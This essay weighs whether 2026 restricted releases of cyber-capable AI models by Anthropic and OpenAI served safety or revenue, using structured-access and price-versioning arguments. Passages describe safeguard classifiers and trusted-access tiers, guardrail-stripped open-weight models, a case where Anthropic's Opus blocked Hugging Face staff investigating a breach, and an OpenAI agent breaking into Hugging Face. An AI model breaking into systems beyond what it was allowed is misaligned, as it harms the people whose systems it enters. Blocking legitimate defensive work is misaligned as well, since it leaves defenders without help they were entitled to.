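# Whether restricted releases of AI models for cyber defence are safety measures or commercial tiers

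## The restricted releases and the three explanations for them

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to release the model to the general public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that its staff had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to repair their own programs and widely used open-source code before attackers obtained a model as capable.

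OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had started its own scheme in February, and between April and November it released four specialised security models to approved users. Both companies gave safety as their reason. Critics replied that a company might also restrict its best model because it lacks the computing capacity to serve more customers, wants to stop rivals from copying the model, or can earn more by reserving it for large clients. The dispute is over which of these reasons explains the restricted releases of 2026. A restricted release makes a model, or its full capabilities, available only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Under general availability, any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can buy the model.

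### Why defenders and attackers want the same model

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is the vendor's repair. Anthropic uses the term zero-day for a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, who have therefore had zero days to fix it. People who compile statistics on attacks use the term more narrowly, for a flaw already under attack when it becomes public. A disclosed flaw normally gets an entry, called a CVE, with a standard identifier in a public record.

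Anthropic's examples include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In a third example, Mythos Preview chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that most servers run, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement.

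Defenders and attackers start the search for such a flaw in the same way. They read the code and look for an assumption that the programmer made but failed to enforce, for example that an incoming message never exceeds a certain length. They then construct an input that violates the assumption, run the program on it and see whether it crashes or leaks data. A defender needs that input so that the maintainers can more easily tell a real flaw from a false alarm and check that their patch works. An attacker needs it as the starting point for an exploit. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender rewrites the faulty code and the attacker tries to turn a crash into control of the machine.

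Developers do distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so the claim in O'Shei's (2026) *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that the two take exactly the same reasoning is a little too strong. When OpenAI released its general model GPT-6 Astra in September, it permitted defensive work such as secure code review and blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. But blocking exploits also blocks some legitimate work, since professional testers write them to prove that a weakness matters. It is even harder to judge intent from a request. OpenAI's own example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from a thief who has obtained someone else's code.

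Developers try to manage this ambiguity in layers. They train the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords. They also add safeguard classifiers, separate systems that inspect requests or answers and block or reroute the dangerous ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* described OpenAI's plans for such tools in late 2025. These layers also stop honest users, so both companies adopted trusted access, a scheme that verifies who users are and what they want the model for, then gives them fewer refusals or a more capable model. Some schemes offer a cyber-permissive model, a version trained or configured to accept security requests that the public version refuses.

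Preventing distillation is a commercial reason to restrict a release. In distillation, a rival asks a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers, reproducing part of the original's ability at a fraction of the development cost. Anyone with enough access can attempt this, so limiting access to verified customers makes copying harder, whatever the developer's reason for the limit.

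### The releases from February to November 2026

Anthropic withheld a whole model in April. OpenAI usually took a milder approach, selling a general model to everyone and keeping a version that was more permissive on cyber tasks for approved users. The scheme began on 5 February with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Security teams could apply for more permissive models by invitation, while individuals went through an identity check. In April OpenAI added further tiers and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest. By then it was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The new model added, among other things, the ability to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Analysts need this ability to examine malware,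 but it would work equally well on a commercial product whose vendor keeps the code secret.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview on 7 May, after launching the ordinary GPT-5.5 in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that a more permissive and more capable update followed in June, still only for vetted companies and researchers. OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of third parties' systems, even for users with trusted access. Meanwhile, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

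In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for security defenders, into two tiers, Blue and Red (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The Red tier provides the purpose-trained models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which The Hacker News (2026) described as a more permissive version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder case for OpenAI because the general model was itself the concern. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties safety precautions to measured risks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests. It then gave Astra to Daybreak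 organisations first and promised it to paying customers within days, but reserved the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the specialised version, announced on 5 November in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, went to an even narrower group.

| Date (2026) | Release | Who got restricted access | What the public got | Source |
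|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified individuals; invited security teams for more permissive models | GPT-5.3-Codex with refusals and automated monitoring | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Eleven outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations | No access to the model | Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Users in the highest trusted-access tiers | Standard GPT-5.4, with more refusals | OpenAI; Help Net Security |
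| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview (OpenAI) | Vetted security researchers and companies; updated version on 22 June | GPT-5.5, on sale since April | SiliconANGLE; Axios |
| 2 June | Expansion of Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 150 further organisations | No access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | Approved customers in Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June and July | OpenAI; The Hacker News |
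| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Daybreak organisations first; strongest capabilities for a few testers | Astra for paying users within days, with exploit creation blocked | Axios; Android Central |
| 6 October | Wider Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Qualifying security professionals, in three tiers, with Claude Mythos 5.1 among the models | Models behind the full blocking classifiers | Anthropic |
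| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with all approved ones to follow within weeks | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI; CNA |

In the same months, Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, and version 5.1 of each, on 1 September. The US government issued orders affecting the June launch, and on 22 June Axios still described the company as "in limbo" with Washington.

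The restrictions in the table differ in kind, and any explanation has to account for the difference. The public could not use Mythos Preview for any purpose, including ordinary programming, where it also led the tests of the time. With GPT-5.4-Cyber and its successors, the public could buy the underlying model and lacked only the version that answers sensitive questions. The specialised versions have also come to differ in ability as well as permissiveness. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra attempts without refusing.

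### Danger, computing capacity and commercial advantage

The argument that these models are dangerous starts from the many old, undiscovered flaws in widely used software. Most stayed hidden for decades because there were too few experts to find them. A model that finds them easily removes that protection for every owner of the software at once, but repair stays slow because someone has to write, test and distribute a patch, and then millions of users have to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not yet patched. If the developer sells the model to everyone on the same day, attackers get it as soon as defenders do and have less work to do.

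The safety argument for restricted release is therefore that it gives defenders a head start, the time between their access to a capability and attackers' access to an equal one. This protects a given system only if its flaws are found and repaired, and the repairs installed, within that time. Accordingly, Anthropic gave technical details only for those of its findings that vendors had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. The company also presented the restriction as temporary. It wanted eventually to offer models of this class at scale, and planned to try out new safeguards first on a less dangerous model from its Opus line. OpenAI also argued for a head start in August, when it wrote of a "narrowing window" for defenders.

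OpenAI itself exposed a weakness in this argument in February, when it said it expected many cyber-capable models to become broadly available soon, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Rapid spread makes early access for defenders urgent, but it also shortens their head start, which at some point becomes too short for slow-moving software owners to use.

A developer may also restrict a release because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone, which does not imply bad faith. Language models run on specialised chips, and a large model that works on its own for hours occupies them for longer than one that gives a single answer. Security work is among the uses that need the most computing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's bug hunt on the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million.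 A developer with too few chips to meet demand can let the service slow down for everyone, take chips away from existing products and from training the next model, or raise the price until enough customers give up. Limiting access to a short list of partners avoids all three. The developer may sincerely believe the model is dangerous and still have been unable to sell it widely, in which case it restricted the release because of the shortage but described the restriction in terms of the danger.

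Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million in free usage for Glasswing participants is only weak evidence against a shortage of computing capacity. The credits are capped and spread over about 50 known organisations, so they commit the company to a predictable amount of computing, whereas general availability would commit it to meeting open-ended demand.

The commercial explanation is that restricting access benefits the developer financially. It hinders distillation, and OpenAI has said that it sees groups trying to distil its models. It also allows commercial tiering, which means selling different versions of a product, or different access to it, to different customers to raise revenue. The Glasswing partners include some of the world's largest software buyers, and participants pay for their use once the free credits end. Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run the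 cloud platforms through which participants can reach the model. It is easy to sell a bank a product that its competitors lack, and announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public also advertises how powerful it is.

The developers behaved like competitors. In April OpenAI tried to use the narrowness of Anthropic's programme as a selling point, promising a more "democratized" alternative, as TechRadar observed, though its own model was not open to everyone either. Google and Anthropic both compete with OpenAI for security customers, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The same outlet reported that OpenAI backs a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The subsidy is evidence against seeing the model as simply a luxury product, but it is not conclusive, because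 companies often subsidise customers they hope to keep.

The three explanations are compatible. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it mentioned both malicious hackers and groups seeking to distil its models in the same statement, and a single identity check works against both. The useful question is therefore whether OpenAI would still have restricted the model if there had been no danger, or if it had had spare chips and no rival to fear.

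### Why a company restricted a model, and whether anyone became safer

Arguments about these releases tend to confuse a company's motive with the effect of the restriction, though the two call for different evidence. Internal reasoning, admission rules, prices and the timing of each decision are evidence of motive, while effect has to be judged from patches and attacks. A company that restricts a model purely for profit can still protect many people, and one that acts from real alarm can achieve nothing if the patches come too late or attackers find another tool.

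Effect is the harder of the two to establish. Anthropic reported in June that the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That shows the model is good at finding flaws, but it is little evidence about the restriction, because the same partners could have found the same flaws had Anthropic sold the model to everybody. Any benefit of the restriction would come from attacks that did not happen because attackers lacked the model, and it has to be weighed against the repairs that excluded defenders were unable to make. Flaws also have to be fixed after they are found. OpenAI developed exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities with GPT-6 Cyber, 588 of them previously unknown, and passed 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed patches. Users become safer only once the maintainers have checked and released those patches and the people who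 run the machines have installed them.

O'Shei accepts that restricted access gives defenders time, but argues that the benefit goes to companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts, while the independent maintainers of the open-source projects those companies rely on stay exposed. Anthropic partly addressed this in April with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a way for maintainers to apply for access. In November, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers in OpenAI's scheme complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If they are right, a restriction can weaken defence even when the developer meant it to help. Neither their complaint nor a long list of repaired flaws would be evidence of whether OpenAI or Anthropic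 acted from caution alone or also had a commercial motive.

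## What each explanation predicts

Researchers had described how to restrict a dangerous AI model several years before Anthropic and OpenAI did so, and economists had explained much earlier how a seller can profit from deliberately limiting a product. Both groups recommend arrangements that look alike from outside, with vetted users, several tiers and a weaker version for the public, so a company's conduct is evidence of its motive only where the recommendations differ. A shortage of computing capacity would mainly affect when models are released, so this section compares only danger and revenue as explanations.

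### Restricting access for safety

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that AI software is both information, a file that people can copy and alter, and a tool that does work for them. A developer that publishes the file gives up control over the tool, but one that keeps the file on its own servers can give people access to only some capabilities, set rules for their use, watch for breaches and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

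Releasing only part of the information does not work nearly as well. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot built at Microsoft. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, and the rest could not run it. Shevlane concluded that anyone with enough technical knowledge to put such a system to good use also has enough to misuse it.

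Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose and with which capabilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version without those restrictions. Shevlane's examples of the second kind include a cap on queries, which makes it harder to train a copy on the model's answers (distillation). The safety explanation therefore predicts measures against distillation as much as the commercial one does, because a copy may have none of the original's safeguards.

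Shevlane did not claim that safety was the only reason for such arrangements. In his main example, OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 to approved users over the internet, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of mass-produced disinformation. He also considered the objection that structured access leaves decisions to developers with "a commercial interest in selling AI services", and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) restates the approach for the most capable systems. It proposes that access should depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse, and that every use should be traceable to an accountable party.

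*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied these ideas to hacking. It introduced the term "differential access" for shaping access to cyber-capable AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. This requires equipping defenders as well as stopping misuse. If a developer denies a strong model to everyone, hostile states may still build or steal one as capable, and defenders will be unprepared for it. The report calls this danger an "offensive overhang" and recommends that even the most restrictive scheme give some defenders access.

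The report sets out three levels of restriction. A developer should promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones through tiers, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. To choose a level, the developer can rate the model on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from no cyber skill (0) to the skill of a well-resourced state (6). Ability varies between tasks, so the highest score should decide, and a model rated 2 at one task and 5 at another counts as a 5.

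The choice of defenders also depends on an organisation's maturity (its ability to use the model well and keep it secure) and its criticality (how much others depend on it). Large cloud companies and makers of operating systems score high on both and come first, along with critical but less mature organisations such as energy utilities, which may need to get protection through their suppliers. Independent security researchers come second. Because they are numerous and hard to supervise, they are likely, according to the report, to be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities rise sharply.

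Choosing defenders this way makes it hard to infer a developer's motive. The report's measures of criticality include market share and revenue share, so a developer that followed them honestly would produce a list much like a salesperson's best accounts. The expectation that independent researchers lose access first also fits a company that cares only about large contracts.

### How long a head start should last, and for whom

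A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the safety explanation implies for the length of a restriction and the choice of partners. Suppose the admitted firms maintain a share s of critical software, flaws occur evenly across that software, and the firms fix their remaining flaws at a rate of r per month. Attackers obtain an equal model after T months. The share of all flaws that the firms have removed by then is:

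s(1 − e^(−rT))

The part in brackets is the fraction of their own flaws that the admitted firms have fixed. If s is 0.6 and r is 0.2, those firms fix about 18% of their remaining flaws each month. A two-month head start then removes about 20% of all flaws, and a six-month one removes 42%. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests, as an example of a common rule, that major software developers get 90 days to search their own systems, which would remove 27%. No delay can remove more than 60%, because the calculation assumes that firms without access fix nothing.

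The benefit of delaying wider access shrinks as fewer flaws remain. In this example, partners fix 11% of all flaws in the first month, 3% in the seventh and 1% in the thirteenth. Excluded firms go without the tool while the restriction lasts. A developer concerned with safety would therefore plan to widen access once its partners had done most of the repairs they could. It would have another reason to do so once attackers had an equal model, because the restriction would then handicap only the excluded defenders.

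No developer can set T alone, because it depends on other people's progress. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments suggest China either already has models with such capabilities or will develop them in just under a year. In the example, an eleven-month head start would let defenders remove 53% of flaws. If China already has the models, defenders have no head start against Chinese state hackers, though they could still have a useful one against criminals who depend on commercial products.

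The formula also ranks potential partners by their share of critical software multiplied by the fraction of its flaws they can fix in time. A firm that has 5% of the software and fixes flaws at a rate of 0.05 a month removes 1.3% of all flaws in six months. A firm with 2% of the software and a rate of 0.5 removes 1.9%, so it should get access first. Repair speed therefore matters more, relative to size, than a list of famous partners would suggest.

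Admitting more firms increases the risk of a leak, because attackers could steal access from any of them. Suppose a wider programme covers 80% of critical software. If nothing leaks, it removes 56% of flaws, compared with 42% for the smaller programme. If a leak cuts the head start from six months to three, the wider programme removes 36%. The safety explanation is therefore consistent with either a small circle or a large one, depending on how well the developer can control access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts a small closed circle with OpenAI's broader, identity-based scheme and finds that the broader one gives different organisations more opportunities to report results that others can reproduce.

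Some critics think access is the wrong thing to concentrate on. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that defenders must find and patch flaws as they always have, and that tiering access to the best tools is not the most effective strategy. The calculation supports part of this. Doubling the speed of repair does as much good as doubling the head start, because r and T appear only as a product. Either raises the two-month result from 20% to 33%. A developer whose partners repair quickly can also widen access sooner, because fewer flaws are left in later months. Doubling the rate raises the share of flaws removed in the first month from 11% to 20%, but lowers the share removed in the seventh from 3% to 2%.

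Several supporters of differential access were also dissatisfied with the 2026 programmes. In Lawfare, the researchers who coined the term wrote that neither Anthropic's release to a small group nor OpenAI's graduated scheme included a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity where organisations most needed it. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt called both programmes important but limited in scope and asked the US government to lead.

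*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a case in which safeguards hindered a defender. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. The model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. A well-designed safety scheme would give organisations under attack quick access. War on the Rocks published a proposal for such a scheme, with verified, logged and auditable access for qualified defenders and emergency admission during a major incident.

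### Restricting access for revenue

Software costs a great deal to develop and little to copy, so cost is a poor guide to what the seller should charge. Varian (1997) explained in *Versioning Information Goods* how sellers can offer several versions at different prices, with customers who value the product more choosing the more expensive versions. The seller does not need to know how much each customer values the product, provided it designs the versions so that customers sort themselves.

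Sellers often have to make the cheap version worse than it could be. Varian quotes the nineteenth-century economist Dupuit, who wrote that French railways left third-class carriages without roofs, although a roof cost little, to "frighten the rich" out of travelling third class. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) notes many cases of manufacturers deliberately damaging part of their output for this reason. Varian retells one in which IBM sold a cheaper laser printer that was identical to the standard model except for a chip that made it print five pages a minute instead of ten. He advises sellers to design for the top of the market first and then remove features. A developer that trains a powerful model and then adds refusals for the public follows the same order.

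This example, again with invented numbers, shows why removing a feature can be profitable. Ten large buyers each value the full model at 100 and a limited one at 40. A hundred small buyers each value the full model at 30 and the limited one at 28, because they rarely need the missing feature. Serving a customer costs nothing.

| What the seller offers | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, priced for large buyers only | 100 | 1,000 |
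| Limited model only, priced for everyone | 28 | 3,080 |
| Full model only, priced for everyone | 30 | 3,300 |
| Both models | 88 for the full model, 28 for the limited one | 3,680 |
| Full model at a personal price for each buyer | 100 for large buyers, 30 for small ones | 4,000 |

The price of 88 comes from what economists call the self-selection constraint. A large buyer values the limited model at 40, so buying it at 28 leaves them 12 better off. If the full model cost 100, it would leave them no gain, and every large buyer would choose the limited model. The full model must leave them at least 12 better off, so the seller can charge no more than 88. Selling both models brings in 380 more than the best single price.

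Most of that money comes from the large buyers. At a single price of 30, each of them gained 70, and now each gains 12. Together they lose 580, while the small buyers gain nothing under either arrangement. Under the commercial explanation, then, large customers are worse off, although some critics describe them as the favoured party. They get the better model, but the seller offers the limited one so that it can charge them more for the better one.

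Versioning can leave society better or worse off. In the example, the seller gains less than the large buyers lose, so the total value falls by 200. Varian found that versioning is more likely to help when it brings in customers who would otherwise have gone without, and Deneckere and McAfee noted that selling damaged goods may leave nobody worse off.

Selling a limited version of a product pays only if the limits reduce its value much more for some buyers than for others. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives the example of cheap air fares that require a Saturday night away, which business travellers dislike because they want to be home for the weekend. McAfee showed that selling a limited version is unprofitable if it keeps the same proportion of the full product's value for every buyer. In the example above, the limited model keeps 40% of the full model's value for large buyers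 and 93% for small ones. If it kept 93% for both, the seller could charge only about 35 for the full model and would earn some 3,150 from the two versions, less than from a single price of 30.

This result makes it hard to recognise a safety measure by how narrow it is. Shevlane recommends withholding the dangerous capability and leaving the safe ones available. In cybersecurity the dangerous capability is exploit writing, which security firms value highly and most programmers never need. The narrow restriction that best protects the public is therefore close to the one a seller would choose to charge professionals more.

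Sellers can also create versions of a product by delaying its release to some customers. Publishers sell the hardback months before the paperback, although the binding accounts for little of the difference in price. In *Versioning*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) describe a market of 40 impatient customers, who value information at 100 immediately and 40 later, and 60 patient ones, who value it at 50 and 30. A seller earns 5,000 by offering only the immediate version, but 5,400 by charging 90 for it and 30 for a delayed version. Giving selected partners early access to an AI model has the same form as publishing a hardback before the paperback.

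If the seller in that case could tell who was impatient, it would earn 7,000 by charging each customer the full value of the immediate version. A company that wanted only revenue would therefore also like to know its customers' identity and purpose, which a trusted-access scheme finds out. But a seller with this information would have no reason to keep the limited version. In the example with 110 buyers, it would earn most by selling everyone the full model at a personal price. Pricing alone therefore does not explain why a developer would refuse an identified customer the full model at any price, unless the developer fears that customers will share access or object to unequal prices.

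Withholding a model from almost everyone is even harder to justify by revenue. Selling only to the ten large buyers earns 1,000. To match the 3,680 from selling two versions, the seller would have to charge each of them 368, more than three times what the model is worth to them. The critic must add another benefit, such as the value of having what competitors lack or protection against distillation. Alternatively, an older model could be the limited version, as Anthropic's Opus line might have been for Mythos Preview. The restriction would then be ordinary versioning, with the newest model at the top.

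### Criteria that separate the explanations

The table lists how a developer worried about danger would behave differently from one interested in revenue. The literature on access and pricing describes these behaviours but does not use them to detect motives. Where the last column names a work, that work directly recommends or explains the practice. The other entries are inferences from the two theories.

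| Criterion | If the reason is danger | If the reason is revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | The developer states it before the decision, and outsiders check the result | Restriction starts when a premium product is ready | *Asymmetry by Design*; the commercial side is inferred |
| Admission | By defensive role and ability to make repairs | By ability to pay | *Asymmetry by Design*; Varian |
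| Mismatches between role and money | The developer refuses some willing payers and admits some who cannot pay | The developer rarely turns away a large payer | Inferred, apart from support for poor defenders, which *Asymmetry by Design* recommends |
| Price | No premium beyond extra costs; discounts for poor defenders | A premium for the restricted version | *Asymmetry by Design* on discounts; Shapiro and Varian on premiums |
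| What the public lacks | Only the dangerous capability, where the developer can separate it | Whatever large buyers value much more than small ones | Shevlane; McAfee |
| Duties of users | Logging, limits on targets, reporting of flaws | As few as possible, since duties put customers off | *Asymmetry by Design* on monitoring; duty to report inferred |
| End of the restriction | A condition named in advance, tied to repairs or safeguards | When a rival's product removes the premium | Inferred, though *Asymmetry by Design* recommends regular reviews |
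| Revenue forgone | The developer accepts a loss | The restriction pays for itself | Inferred |

The date a threshold was set matters because a company can write a rule to fit a decision it has already made. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that developers put "trigger points" into their published safety policies, so that differential access begins automatically when a model reaches a given level of cyber ability. Outside checks matter because a high danger rating is useful to a developer's sales staff as well as its safety staff.

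Admissions are most informative when the applicant is either important to cyber defence or wealthy, but not both. A large cloud company is both, so its presence on a list does little to distinguish the two explanations. A volunteer who maintains a widely used encryption library would qualify only as a defender, and a rich company that maintains no software others depend on would qualify only as a customer. Access for rivals is also informative. The report suggests that a third party might run the vetting, partly because a defender may compete with the developer. A developer that gave a direct competitor's security team the same access as everyone else would be putting protection ahead of at least one commercial interest.

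Free access for people who cannot pay is fairly weak evidence of a safety motive, because a developer may be able to serve a few hundred open-source maintainers at little cost, and some of them may later recommend the product to employers. Refusing a company that offers a large sum is much harder to explain by revenue. A high price is not clear evidence of a commercial tier either, since a model that uses more computing per task can cost more without a higher profit margin. It is more informative to compare the prices of the restricted and public versions of the same model.

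Duties on users distinguish the explanations better than identity checks do. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that developers have a commercial incentive to compete by monitoring less, because customers like privacy. Intrusive logging can therefore drive customers away, although it also helps catch those who are distilling the model. A duty to report discovered flaws to the people who maintain the software does nothing against distillation, and it benefits users of that software who have never paid the AI developer. A purely commercial seller would have less reason to impose this duty than any other.

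When a developer lifts a restriction, this is good evidence of its motive only if it said beforehand what would lead it to do so. If a rival puts an equally capable model on general sale, a company concerned with danger might lift its restriction because attackers now have the capability anyway, and a company concerned with revenue might do so because customers will no longer pay extra. If the company had promised to widen access once its safeguards passed a specified test, whether it kept that promise would be evidence of its motive.

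### How much an observation can show

Many facts about the 2026 releases are about equally likely under either explanation, so they should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks danger and revenue are equally likely to be the main reason for a restriction, then learns that the developer checks users' identities. If the probability of such checks is 80% when danger is the main reason and 70% when revenue is, the probability that danger is the main reason rises only from 50% to 53%.

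A developer might instead turn away a rich customer with no defensive role. Suppose the probability of this is 0.6 if danger is the reason for the restriction and 0.1 if revenue is. Even odds then become 6 to 1 in favour of danger, which is a probability of 86%. This second observation is less likely than the first under both explanations, but it is far more informative because the strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The numbers are illustrative, and people can reasonably disagree about the right ones for a given fact.

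Weak evidence adds up slowly. Five independent observations like the identity check would bring the probability to 66%, but observations about one release are seldom independent. A company that decides to vet its users will also have an application form, a list of approved organisations and several tiers. These and the identity check all follow from the same decision, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

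The number of tiers fits both explanations. The sample scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* has three, graded by trust. A careful risk assessment could lead to that number, but so could textbook marketing advice. Varian recommends three versions where the market has no obvious divisions, because people shy away from extremes. In an experiment he describes, 43% of shoppers chose the more expensive of two microwave ovens. The share choosing that oven rose to 60% in another group, which was also offered a third, still more expensive one.

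These calculations also assume that a release had one main reason. If OpenAI or Anthropic was motivated by both danger and revenue, we would usually see signs of each, such as a real danger threshold and a high price for vetted customers. In that case, evidence that danger was a motive would not count against revenue also being one.

### Costly restrictions as signals

A company can say that it acts from caution without giving anything up, so the claim alone shows little. Giving up money for the sake of caution is more convincing. Economists call an action a costly signal when it is worth taking only for someone who has the quality it is meant to show. *Asymmetry by Design* provides some basis for applying the idea here, since it warns that differential access can be costly for the developer and says that a realistic account of the threat can help justify the expense.

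Suppose the seller with two versions refuses to sell the full model to five of the ten large buyers because they have no defensive role, and they buy the limited model at 28 instead of the full one at 88. The seller loses 60 on each of them, or 300 in all, about 8% of its revenue. A developer that believes the five might leak or misuse the model could accept that loss for the sake of safety, but one that cares only about revenue would have sold them the full model. On these assumptions, the refusal distinguishes between the two kinds of developer.

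But the refusal may bring in money later. Other customers may trust a company that appears responsible, regulators may treat it more gently, and the restriction advertises the model. If these benefits are worth 400 to the seller, the refusal gains it 100 overall, and a developer with no concern for safety would refuse the five buyers too. The refusal also costs less if the refused customers wait and buy the full model a few months later.

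An outsider using forgone revenue as evidence of a safety motive must estimate both the loss and what the company could expect to gain from being seen to accept it. The loss is hard to estimate, and the value of a reputation can take years to appear. The best evidence would be revenue the company gave up without publicising it and with no reason to expect customers or regulators to notice, but outsiders are also least likely to learn of such cases.

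## Company documents on reasons, admission and price

The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their restricted models list which rule a decision followed, who could apply, what access cost and what users had to promise. They don't include an estimate of the revenue the companies gave up. A published price or admission rule is better evidence than a stated reason, because applicants would notice if the company charged a different price or applied a different rule.

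### Anthropic's decision and its safety policy

In a system card, a developer reports a new model's test results and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states that the company withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber abilities, but names no other reasons. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's written rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, so the restriction was discretionary.

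The same card shows why the policy did not require it. Anthropic assessed the model in four areas, none of which covers hacking by customers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned behaviour by the model, and the automation of research. A model able to break into every major operating system could therefore pass all four assessments. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and that for novel weapons it would stay low even if the model went on general sale. It was less confident in its conclusion on automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

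This can be read as a failure of the policy, which did not cover the danger that worried Anthropic most. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic wrote the policy for other kinds of catastrophe and used its judgement when a new problem appeared. Either way, the company had no published threshold for hacking ability that Mythos Preview crossed, which counts somewhat against the safety explanation. The footnote counts slightly in its favour, because a company looking for an excuse could have claimed that its safety policy required the restriction, and Anthropic expressly declined to do so.

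The chronology is consistent with the stated reason, but also with a commercial one. Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. According to the card, testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days by itself, and the company decided on a limited release for that reason. It also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to examine risks such as hacking. The announcement came six weeks after the internal release, which was enough time to make a safety decision and also to choose commercial partners.

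Anthropic has also been criticised for how it handles its written commitments. The policy requires it to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable new model changes its risk analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed the deadline for doing so. The discussion appeared in the system card on 7 April, but Anthropic said in the Glasswing announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The discussion was late only if the policy treats that early use as deployment. The dispute is weak evidence about why Anthropic restricted the model, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the company's voluntary promises.

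One such promise concerned wider release, which Anthropic said in April would depend on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it wrote that these safeguards would have to be "highly robust", and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. It set no date and no test for the safeguards to pass. One week later it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale.

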